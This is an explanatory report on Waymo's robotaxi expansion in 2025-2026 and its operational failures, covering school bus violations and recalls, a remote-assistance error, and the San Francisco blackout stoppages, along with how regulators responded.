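# Waymo's growth and its operational failures, 2025–2026

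## Waymo's service, its growth and the August 2026 report

Waymo runs driverless taxis, or robotaxis. It began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and operates the largest robotaxi service in the United States. In August 2026, Emmy Martin reported in the New York Times that the service was growing faster than ever and that its glitches were increasing too. The Star reprinted the article under the title *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*.

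Martin put the fleet at nearly 4,000 cars, up from about 700 early in 2025. The cars were in 15 metropolitan areas and provided about 500,000 paid trips a week. Over the same period, Waymo's cars had frozen during a power cut in San Francisco, blocked streets around the city's Fourth of July fireworks, driven into floodwater, and entered freeway lanes closed for construction. Waymo had issued three federal recalls since December, as many as in the 22 months before. A recall is a notice of a safety defect that a manufacturer files with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The industry calls a situation that nobody prepared the software for an "edge case", and people disagree about whether the term fits these events. Sandy Karp, a Waymo spokesperson, told the Times that the recalls were proactive and that the rate of edge cases was falling as the company expanded.

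### How a ride works

Riders use Waymo's app to order an electric car that arrives with nobody in the driver's seat, either a Jaguar I-PACE or an Ojai, a van from the Chinese carmaker Zeekr. The Ojai became available to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August 2026 (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*).

Waymo's automated driving system (ADS) consists of the sensors, computers and software that drive the car. The fleet uses the fifth and sixth generations of the system. The sixth, used in the Ojai, has 13 cameras, 4 lidars (sensors that measure distance with laser light) and 6 radars, according to Rallies' *Alphabet Guides $180B CapEx After 31% EPS Gain*. That is 42 percent fewer sensors than the fifth generation has.

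The software repeats the same basic steps many times a second. It combines the sensor readings into a model of the car's surroundings and matches that model to a detailed map that Waymo prepares in advance. It then estimates what each nearby car, cyclist and pedestrian will do next, and picks a path and a speed.

Errors at any of these steps can put the car in the wrong place, and some have led to recalls. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) covered a defect that involved both the software and the map that the cars were using. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that a change to the prediction step led to the school bus recall of December 2025. The last step, choosing what to do, involves ranking one danger against another. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said that cars drove into freeway construction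 zones partly because they wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

Remote staff can answer queries from Waymo's cars or give them guidance, which the company calls remote assistance. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's California cars used remote assistance about four times per 100 rides in the third quarter of 2026.

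The company also decides where and when the system may drive. Engineers call these limits the "operational design domain". The limits that California has approved cover every type of road, speed limit and hour of the day, and all rain and fog, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to one of the state's regulators. The only weather they exclude is widespread snow or ice on the road. Waymo can tighten the limits for some or all of its cars at any time, for example by hour, type of road or weather. If a car meets conditions outside the limits, the system should bring it to what the filing calls a "minimal risk condition", for instance by pulling over.

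Because the permit excludes so little, Waymo makes most of the judgments about what its cars can handle. When the company kept them off freeways in the spring of 2026, or away from flood-prone roads, it was restricting them more than the state required.

### Cars, cities and trips

Waymo does not regularly publish the size of its fleet. The best dated figures come from its recalls, because a manufacturer must state in each one how many vehicles or systems may have the defect. The first figure is from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), and the May 2025 figure is from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). The May 2026 figure is from NHTSA's acknowledgement letter to Waymo, and the latest is from Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

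| Date of filing | Vehicles | What the count covered |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Fifth generation, software older than December 20, 2023 |
| June 2024 | 672 | Fifth generation, software older than May 29, 2024 |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Fifth generation, software older than November 7, 2024 |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Fifth generation, software from August 20 to November 5, 2025 |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Fifth and sixth generations |
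| July 2026 (amended) | 3,871 | Fifth generation, cars capable of driverless freeway driving |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Fifth and sixth generations, apparently the whole fleet |

These counts are hard to reconcile with the figure of about 700 cars early in 2025. The May 2025 recall covered 1,212 vehicles with software from before November 2024. The recall may have included every car with the software, even those not carrying passengers, but no source confirms this. By August 2026 the fleet had more than quintupled if it started at 700 cars, or roughly tripled if it started at 1,212.

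The recall counts also only partly support the phrase "faster than ever". Judging by the software dates, the fleet grew by about 1,850 vehicles in the year to November 2025 and by about 1,400 the following year. The comparison is rough because the recalls did not all cover the same kinds of vehicle, but it does not show the fleet growing faster in 2026.

The number of cities grew quickly. In January 2026 Waymo was selling rides in four states: California, Arizona, Georgia and Texas. By September it had added Florida, Tennessee and Colorado. The Times's count of 15 metropolitan areas included four (Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa) where cars had only just begun to drive without a specialist at the wheel and where Waymo had said employees would ride first. When Waymo took its first public riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on September 1, it said it was open to riders in 14 cities.

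Most of Waymo's cars are still in its older markets. According to a Bloomberg breakdown reproduced in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026), San Francisco had more than 1,200 cars, Los Angeles more than 900 and Phoenix more than 500, together about two-thirds of the fleet. Denver, San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio had a few dozen each.

Waymo also opened freeway rides to the public in the Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, according to Knutsson in *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* that in mid-August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid passenger service in the state, let Waymo expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego. The approval covers 18 counties, whereas Waymo had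 reported trips from five. In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week, according to Lambert (2026) in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*. It plans to increase its fleet fivefold and expand to another dozen American cities and ten other countries, according to Herger (2026) in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*.

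Waymo's growth in trips is harder to track than its growth in cities because every national total comes from the company itself, usually as a round number with "more than" in front of it. WardsAuto quoted more than 50,000 paid trips a week in June 2024, and The Robot Report quoted more than 250,000 at the time of the May 2025 recall. Waymo reported more than 450,000 in a January 2026 filing in California. It announced 500,000 in late March, and on November 17 a spokesperson still put the total at over half a million, according to the forecasting group FutureSearch. Alphabet gave no weekly figure on its earnings calls in July and October. Weekly trips may have risen well past 500,000 since March, but Waymo has not published a figure that shows this.

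Data for California is more detailed because the CPUC requires Waymo to report its trips and publishes the figures. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. According to Hubbard's analysis of the data, this was a monthly record and 50 percent above September 2025. However, the third-quarter total was 3 percent below the second quarter's, as weekly rides had fallen to an average of about 288,000 across July and August. Hubbard connects the dip with the pause in freeway driving after the construction-zone incidents. By Hubbard's account, the pause ended in late July and freeway access returned gradually. September's weekly average was only about 8 percent above the previous weekly peak, in April.

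Miles have grown faster than rides. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter, 18 percent more than in the second, and 47.9 percent of them were without a rider. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been preparing new territory, or that the partial return of freeways may have left cars poorly distributed, but notes that the data don't show which explanation is right. Nationally, FutureSearch puts weekly driverless miles at about 3.9 million in the second quarter and 6 million by late November. Fraga (2026) reports in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* that the cumulative total passed 300 million miles in October. If empty driving rose elsewhere as it did in California, the national mileage overstates the growth in service to passengers.

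The expansion does not yet pay for itself. Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion, but the Alphabet division that includes it lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). The division includes other ventures, so not all of that loss is Waymo's.

### Why new cities open faster

Franklin Trujillo, who leads Waymo's expansion team, acknowledged to the Times that the pace had quickened. Trujillo said this was because software developed in one place increasingly works in the next, so Waymo does not have to retrain it for each city.

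Waymo still introduces its service to a new city in stages. It first maps the streets and tests with specialist drivers at the wheel, which is how it planned to start in Germany, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). Next, the cars carry employees with no one at the wheel. Members of the public then join from a waiting list, and finally anyone with the app can order a ride.

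The last of these stages has become much shorter. Dallas and Houston took their first public riders in February 2026 and opened to everyone in August, about six months later. In Nashville, this stage lasted from April to late June. In San Diego and Tampa, it lasted six weeks, from September 1 to October 14, the date Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gives for their full opening.

This is consistent with Trujillo's account but does not prove it, because the time between a waiting list and a full opening also depends on how many cars Waymo has to spare and how much risk it will accept. In the January filing, the company described its technology as "highly transferable to new environments", but also wrote that it studies how people drive in each new area, updates the software accordingly, and validates the system before any driverless operation there. The schedule of openings does not show how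 well that validation detects rare local conditions.

### Who regulates what

NHTSA regulates the vehicle. It oversees recalls, investigates suspected defects and can write safety standards. In 2026 it began to develop standards for driverless cars. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes recommendations, but cannot order a company to do anything. Both agencies opened investigations after a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica in January 2026.

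Waymo also needs approval from two California regulators. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether and where a driverless car may operate, and the CPUC decides whether the company may carry paying passengers in it. The DMV approved Waymo's larger California territory on November 21, 2025. In January 2026, Waymo asked the CPUC to approve a matching passenger safety plan. The CPUC allowed the expansion that August, almost nine months after the DMV did.

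The DMV can also withdraw permission quickly. In November 2026 it barred Waymo from California's freeways, calling the repeated entry of its cars into active construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order applied only in California, but Waymo chose to stop freeway driving in the rest of the country too.

Judging by San Francisco, cities have the least formal power, although the consequences fall on their streets and emergency crews. Before the Fourth of July fireworks, Waymo agreed to restrict where riders could hail its cars and sent an employee to the city's emergency center. After the evening went badly, Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary to ask for state standards on driverless cars during major events and emergencies. He also backed a federal bill on how emergency workers can reach the companies and move the cars, but did not issue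 an order to Waymo.

### How a software recall works

In an ordinary car recall, the manufacturer writes to owners, who take their cars to a dealer. Waymo owns its whole fleet and can update the software remotely, so its recalls need neither step. Waymo still writes a report to NHTSA describing the defect, the risk, the number of vehicles, the history of the problem and the remedy, and NHTSA publishes it.

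Two internal bodies handle a problem before it reaches that point. The Field Safety Committee deals with events on the road and can order a quick software change or tighter operating limits. The Safety Board decides whether the problem requires a recall.

Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case behind the school bus recall on September 22, 2025. Engineers traced the behavior in October, and on October 30 the Field Safety Committee decided to send out a correction outside the normal release schedule. All affected cars had it by November 17. On December 2, the Safety Board considered the issue alongside figures on how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided on a recall. Waymo filed the report on December 10, more than eleven weeks after the first known case and more than three weeks after the last car had received the update.

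Waymo did not yet have a permanent remedy when it reported the flooding recall of May 2026. As an interim remedy, it had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by April 20. In its letter, NHTSA required the company to file an amended report once it had a permanent remedy. The agency also reminded Waymo, the only owner of the recalled vehicles, to submit a draft notice to owners.

Both patterns appeared in November 2026, when Waymo filed two recalls on the same day. It had completed an update on November 6 for the recall over manual traffic control at intersections, but was still working on a remedy for the one over closed freeway lanes, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported. The cars are staying off freeways for now.

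In these cases Waymo identified the defect, chose the remedy and decided it was good enough to deploy. NHTSA's main check comes afterwards. If the problem seems to persist, the agency can open a recall query to investigate whether the recall fixed the defect. It opened one in November 2026 on the school bus recall, covering nearly 3,000 vehicles, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

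## Driving past stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, its red lights flash and a stop sign swings out from its side. Blad (2026) notes in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that every state then requires drivers in both directions to stop on a two-lane road without a median.

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street on the bus's right. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and away along its left side, passing close to children who were getting off and then passing the extended stop arm. A news report of the incident led NHTSA to open a preliminary evaluation, an early stage of a defect investigation, on October 17. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists only that case, but with Waymo's cars covering about two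 million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened already. Cameras on school buses in Austin were recording such incidents.

### How the defect worked

Waymo explained the behavior in the recall report that NHTSA published in December. The software has features that keep the cars from holding up "priority vehicles", a group that includes public buses and school buses. At a stopped school bus, these features could produce the following sequence:

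1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. The software predicted what the bus and other vehicles nearby would do next.
3. From those predictions it calculated that the car might be in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
4. It ranked clearing the way above staying put, and the car drove on before the lights went off or the arm folded back.

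The features had been in the software for some time without causing this. Waymo wrote that the behavior appeared only with the release of August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. That release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do, and the software then sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking another road user. But a bus with its stop arm out is not about to move, as the vehicle safety specialist Phil Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, so the car had no reason to move even if it was in the bus's path.

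The first event that Waymo later tied to the defect happened on the same day as the Atlanta incident. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Nobody issued a ticket, and Waymo gave no location. It may be a different event from the one in Atlanta, where the car stopped first. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all from September 25 to November 14, and said no collisions had occurred.

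The correction changed the last step so that the software no longer ranked moving out of the way above staying stopped for a school bus. All 3,067 affected cars had it by November 17. Waymo did not describe the update's other changes to how the cars behave around school buses.

Waymo had not yet filed a recall on November 24, when the head of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation emailed the company to ask whether it had developed a fix and, if so, whether it planned to file a recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall eight days later. Waymo called the recall voluntary, but the timing suggests that the question had some influence.

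The December recall brought no new software, because its remedy was the November update already on the cars. The recall report shows only one attempt to solve the problem, though Koopman and the Austin school district have both treated the update and the recall as two.

### What the school districts recorded

Austin has the most complete record. The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. BusPatrol, which supplies the cameras, passes on video of suspected violations, and police issue a $300 ticket for each one they confirm. Atlanta's cases depend on someone catching a car as it illegally passes a bus, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

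Austin ISD's count of Waymo violations rose over the school year. FOX 7 Austin reported in *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* that the first 19 occurred between August 19, the first day of school, and November 14. School Transportation News reported a total of 24 by mid-January, and The Texas Tribune (2026) reported 25 in early March. Audacy reported another violation on March 25.

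| Period | Violations in Austin | Average per week | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 19 to November 14, 2025 | 19 | 1.5 | Rollout began November 5 |
| November 15, 2025 to mid-January 2026 | 5 | 0.6 | On every car from November 17 |
| Mid-January to March 25, 2026 | 2 | 0.2 | On every car |

The counts are not perfectly consistent. Blad reported 23 violations in late January, for instance, and one of the two in the last row may be a case from January 14. School holidays also account for part of the drop in the second row. Violations continued after the update but became much less frequent, even though Waymo was expanding in Austin at the time. This decline supports the company's statement to a local television station that it had seen "material improvement".

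Austin ISD concluded early on that the fix had failed. On November 5, Waymo wrote to the district that software updates were in place. Two weeks later, the district's lawyers replied that five violations had occurred since that letter. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road (Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025)). These violations are weak evidence about whether the fix worked, because the last of the 19 was on November 14, so all five happened during the rollout, when some cars still had the old software. But Waymo had told the district that the updates were in place before they had reached the whole fleet.

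The later violations are harder to explain because every car had already received the update. The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, says in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* that on December 1 a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. Blad describes another violation on December 19, when every car had had the update for a month, in which a car moved through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus.

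Atlanta's school district told Blad in January that it had recorded nine violations since May 2025. Los Angeles Unified, in another of Waymo's large markets, said it had no documented incidents.

### Austin's request to stop at school hours

In the November letter, Austin ISD demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo "did not agree with our risk assessment and respectfully declined to stop operating," Sneed said, according to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). When Waymo announced the recall in December, it said that its recent software fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service, according to Axios's *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Atlanta's district also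 asked Waymo not to offer rides at pickup and drop-off times.

The district could do little to enforce its demand. Texas barred cities from regulating driverless cars in 2017, and the state's permit rules did not take effect until May 2026, so the district had to rely on tickets. Waymo paid each one on time, according to Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, but 25 tickets at $300 come to only $7,500. Pickford told The Texas Tribune that "the Waymos were not learning", whereas human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket.

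The district's request was broad, covering more than eight hours of each school day, including both rush hours. Koopman argues that Waymo had narrower options. It could have treated stopped school buses as outside its operating limits until it had a proven fix. In practice, that might have meant keeping cars away from bus routes at the relevant times, since Austin ISD has had a bus tracking app since 2016 and districts publish their stops. Waymo could also have programmed its cars to treat every stopped school bus as if it were loading children, or put specialist drivers in the cars near schools. It later restricted its cars in similar ways for floods and freeway construction, so it had the means to do so here.

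Instead, Waymo kept operating and gathered more data. In early December the district lent it a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session. The company said it had collected data on various light patterns and conditions and was reviewing the results. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, later told a Senate hearing that the company was evaluating each school bus incident and had already put some of the resulting fixes into its software, according to The Verge. Waymo did not specify in these statements whether it had retrained the software on the Austin data. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transportation, told School Transportation News that there were two or three more violations after the test.

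### A wrong answer from a remote worker

The NTSB opened its own investigation on January 23, 2026, and in March it released preliminary findings on one Austin case, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). This case is the best documented since the fix, and its cause differed from the one in the recall report.

Shortly before 8 a.m. on January 12, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through-lanes each way. Its red lights were flashing and both of its stop arms were out. A Waymo car with no passengers, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo system sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove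 past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed.

In this case the software at first correctly kept the car stopped while it waited for an answer. The mistake was human, but Waymo's design made it possible. The system let a person hundreds of miles away settle a question with a fixed legal consequence, and the car acted on the answer while the arms were still extended. An update that stops the software from giving way to priority vehicles would not have prevented this.

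In a December 3 letter, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had already told Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria the software or an agent uses to decide that a car may go. Waymo's answers were due on January 20, eight days after the incident on East Oltorf Street.

The NTSB is also looking at the January 14 case, which involved a bus on a special-needs route, and has added the March 25 violation to its investigation. It has not yet determined a probable cause. Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

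### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's main defense is that its safety performance around school buses is "superior to human drivers". Peña expressed confidence in that claim in a January statement quoted by Blad, and wrote that the cars "safely navigate thousands of school bus encounters weekly" and that none of the Austin events had involved a collision.

Human drivers also often pass stopped school buses. The association of state directors of school transportation estimates, based on a survey, that this happens illegally 42 million times a year nationwide. On East Oltorf Street, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers. Austin ISD issued more than 7,000 violations in the first semester of the school year, 24 of them to Waymo.

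But Koopman puts Waymo's Austin fleet at only about 200 cars, which works out to 12 violations for every 100 cars. For human drivers, Koopman estimates roughly 1 per 100, based on a local population of around 700,000 and two cars per household. On these figures, Waymo's rate was perhaps ten times higher.

That overstates the gap, because a robotaxi spends much more time on the road than a private car. NHTSA's figures from October 2025 were two million miles a week for an estimated 2,000 vehicles, or about 1,000 miles per car, which is roughly four times the average for an American car. Waymo's cars were therefore probably passing stopped school buses at two or three times the human rate per mile up to mid-January. The two violations from then to late March would put Waymo below the human rate by the same calculation, but two cases are too few to show much.

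A better measure would be the share of encounters with a loading school bus in which the car fails to stop. In its December letter, NHTSA requested part of this data, the number of times each Waymo vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Peña's "thousands" a week is too vague to calculate the rate and does not separate buses loading children from buses in ordinary traffic. Without that rate and an equivalent one for human drivers, no public evidence supports the claim of superiority. The rough evidence for the fall of 2025 suggests that Waymo's cars did worse than human drivers.

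Pickford said that about 98 percent of the drivers who received a ticket in the first semester did not receive a second. Comparing one driver with a fleet of 200 cars is not quite fair, because the fleet encounters many more buses. But all the cars run the same software, and Waymo can correct them all within two weeks. Repeated violations after a correction are therefore stronger evidence about Waymo than they would be about a group of unrelated drivers.

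People also disagree about which human driver to use as the standard. The average includes everyone who ignores stop arms. Koopman argues that a robotaxi should be at least as safe in any specific situation as a careful and competent driver, and such a driver stops for a school bus. The absence of injuries also does not prove that the cars were safe. Waymo acknowledged in the recall report that driving past a stopped bus may raise the risk of a collision, but added that the sensors for detecting pedestrians were working throughout. None of the cars hit a child at a school bus, but one hit a child near a school in Santa Monica that January.

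### The recall query

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation and opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. In the opening document, the agency wrote that it had identified "a large number of reported incidents" and that most of them happened after November 17, 2025, the date Waymo said the fix was complete (Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026)). NHTSA will also try to determine the cause of the later incidents (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). The query can lead the agency to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo's freeway recalls raise a similar question about a fix that did not hold.

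NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, and what it has disclosed is hard to reconcile with the public counts. Austin recorded 19 violations before the fix was complete and about seven afterwards. Even if every Atlanta violation reported by January except the one on September 22 came after the fix, most of the two districts' cases would still predate it. NHTSA must therefore have counted incidents that the districts did not make public, or left out many that Austin made public.

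There is some evidence for each explanation. The December letter required Waymo to disclose every alleged incident it knew of, including those that led to no ticket, so NHTSA may have a much longer list than the school districts do. But the opening document mentions only eight citations from Austin. That is close to the number the district recorded after the fix, though NHTSA has not explained how it arrived at its figure.

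Waymo responded that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. This does not contradict NHTSA, because the later incidents could all have happened between November and March. If true, the lack of citations is also the strongest evidence in Waymo's favor. Austin's cameras caught 19 violations in the first three months of the 2025 school year, and by Waymo's account the cameras led to no tickets in the same months of 2026. The evidence is weaker for other cities, because a district without cameras on its buses will miss most violations, and the first event that Waymo tied to the defect did not lead to a ticket.

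### One defect or several

The public evidence suggests that at least some of the incidents after the update had causes other than the original defect. The update may also have failed to fix that defect.

The January 12 case is the clearest, since a remote agent's answer caused the car to drive on. Videos from the fall of 2025 also show behavior that the recall report does not explain well. The defect Waymo described begins with a car that has stopped or is stopping. But in several of the Austin recordings, Waymo cars kept accelerating past the buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Hafezizadeh likewise said that some did not stop at all. A car that never slows down may not have detected the bus's signals. The data collection in December fits this explanation, because recordings of different light patterns would help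 the software recognize an active school bus but have little bearing on how it treats priority vehicles.

The dates and counts also suggest that the defect did not cause every violation. Waymo wrote that the defect first appeared in the August 2025 release, but Atlanta's count of violations goes back to May. Waymo tied only 12 citations to the defect, while Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by mid-November. At least seven of Austin's violations must have had another cause, or one that Waymo had not established.

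The original defect could still have persisted in some situations. On a bus camera, a car that stops and then drives on looks much the same whether the software calculated that the car was blocking the bus or misread the lights. Waymo's logs would show which happened, and NHTSA asked the company in its December letter to explain the software's decisions in each incident. Koopman suspects that a shift toward end-to-end machine learning, in which one trained model handles most of the driving, has made errors in rare situations like this harder to correct, but he presents this as speculation.

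The answer affects what NHTSA can ask for. If the original defect remained, Waymo would have to fix the remedy it declared complete in November 2025. If the causes were different, that remedy may have worked as described, but the recall covered only part of the problem, and Waymo would have been fixing other school bus failures since December without filing a recall for them.

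## The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

During a power cut in San Francisco on Saturday, December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars sent its remote staff more questions than they could handle, and many of the cars stood still in traffic until somebody replied. This was a different weakness in remote assistance from the one on East Oltorf Street about three weeks later, when a remote worker gave a car the wrong answer.

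### How the evening went

The power cut began with a fire at a substation owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the city's electricity supplier. According to PG&E's account in Smart Cities Dive, the outage started at 1:09 p.m., peaked two hours later and affected about 130,000 customers. Nearly a third of the city lost power. Traffic lights went dark on major streets, police directed traffic, and the city's emergency department advised residents to stay home. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that cellular networks also failed.

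Waymo's (2026) filing to the CPUC on January 30 is the most detailed account of its part in the evening. Some traffic lights were out as early as noon, an hour before PG&E says the power cut began, but at first the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. Around 5 p.m. requests to remote staff rose well above the usual level and replies slowed. Some cars stayed at dark intersections while they waited for a reply. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended rides and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back.

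Waymo announced the suspension a little after 7 p.m., according to Mission Local (2025). Lightsource reports that Mayor Lurie later said he had phoned the company that Saturday and asked it to remove the cars immediately. The time of the call is not public, so it is unclear whether Waymo had already decided to stop. Service resumed on Sunday, except in a few areas still without power.

One rider, Michele Riva, was a minute from the end of the trip when the car stopped at a busy, dark intersection. Riva could not reach Waymo's support line and walked the rest of the way (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*).

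### Counting the stops

Waymo told the CPUC that its fleet logged 1,593 "stoppage events" in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The CPUC defines such an event as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Only 829 Waymo cars drove in the area during those hours, so some must have stopped more than once. The Times article in The Star gave the number of stops, nearly 1,600, as the number of frozen cars.

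The count is an imperfect measure of the stops caused by the dark traffic lights. Waymo wrote that it may include stops caused by ordinary congestion or other people's erratic driving. It also leaves out waits of less than two minutes.

The length of the longest stops is not publicly known. Waymo gave no durations when the CPUC asked for them. Its representatives declined again at a March 2 hearing held by a committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, according to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority. The best evidence is that a Waymo car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. The delay does not show exactly how long the car was stopped, but it suggests that some stops far exceeded the two-minute threshold.

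The car drove on by itself after more than 96 percent of the stops. That leaves at most 63 stops after which somebody retrieved the car, including cars parked out of the way of traffic. The SFCTA reports at least 63. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a Waymo spokesperson counted 62 retrievals by the company's roadside staff or tow trucks and two cases in which emergency workers moved a car.

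The city described more serious effects on emergency services than Waymo did. In January, Waymo told the CPUC that it could not speculate about what emergency crews had experienced, and mentioned only the two cars that crews had moved. The March hearing revealed that at least three cars had directly hindered emergency services. Besides delaying the ambulance, Waymos had blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. A 911 dispatcher had spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency workers. Since July 2026, a state rule has required companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

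Waymo was slow to release figures on the stoppages. At a CPUC conference on January 9, it claimed that the data was confidential, and Axios published *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) the same day. Waymo disclosed the total three weeks later but said it still claimed the right to keep similar data confidential in future.

### Why the cars waited

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, so the car stops and waits its turn before crossing. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), which Waymo posted three days after the power cut, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the software sometimes asks remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had added this check when it had few cars, and the check had worked in smaller outages. The company was still using it with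 a fleet of about 3,000.

The check makes sense for a single intersection. A light that looks dark may have lost power, or the cameras may have a poor view of it, and driving through an unseen red light could be deadly. But in a blackout, hundreds of cars send nearly the same query within a short time.

The cars also depended on remote agents' answers more than Waymo's general descriptions of remote assistance suggest. In a 2026 letter to Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts, which Markey published with other company responses, Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, wrote that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent replies. But Waymo told the CPUC that at dark signals the cars "wait until their requests are addressed", so a late answer left a car standing in the road.

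In an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025), Koopman said the cars did not appear to have had a software failure and called the event an "operational management failure". The timeline supports this, since Waymo kept taking passengers until nearly an hour after the requests surged, even though traffic lights had been out for hours and its own facilities had lost power.

The software was still part of the problem because Waymo had no system for telling the cars that a whole district was without power. Each car had to contact remote staff separately. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society also points out in an analysis that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if remote staff deal with one car at a time.

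### How a queue forms

A simple example shows how a team that copes easily on a normal day can fall far behind. All the numbers are invented.

Suppose a city has 800 robotaxis and 10 remote workers, who each take 30 seconds to answer a request from a car. The workers can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day each car sends a request every 80 minutes, so the workers receive 10 a minute. They are busy half the time, and the cars hardly wait.

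Now the traffic lights fail, and each moving car needs an answer every 20 minutes. The 800 cars send 40 requests a minute, but the workers can still answer only 20. The backlog grows by about 20 cars a minute at first, then more slowly, because waiting cars do not send new requests.

| Minutes after the lights fail | Cars waiting | Wait for a car that joins the queue then |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88 | 4 minutes |
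| 10 | 157 | 8 minutes |
| 20 | 253 | 13 minutes |
| 60 | 380 | 19 minutes |

The queue levels off at 400 cars, half the fleet, because the 400 still moving send exactly 20 requests a minute. Requests per car have risen only fourfold, but the wait has grown from almost nothing to 20 minutes.

Doubling the staff at the start would just about keep up with the requests. Reducing the requests works better, especially early on. If the cars return to their normal rate of requests after 10 minutes, the workers clear the backlog in about 14 minutes. If the cars take an hour to return to that rate, clearing the backlog takes about 31 minutes.

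Waymo's remote staff serve several cities, so the company could in principle assign some of them to requests from San Francisco. But the staff were also dealing with gridlock, in which one stuck car can trap others and create new problems.

### What remote staff can and cannot do

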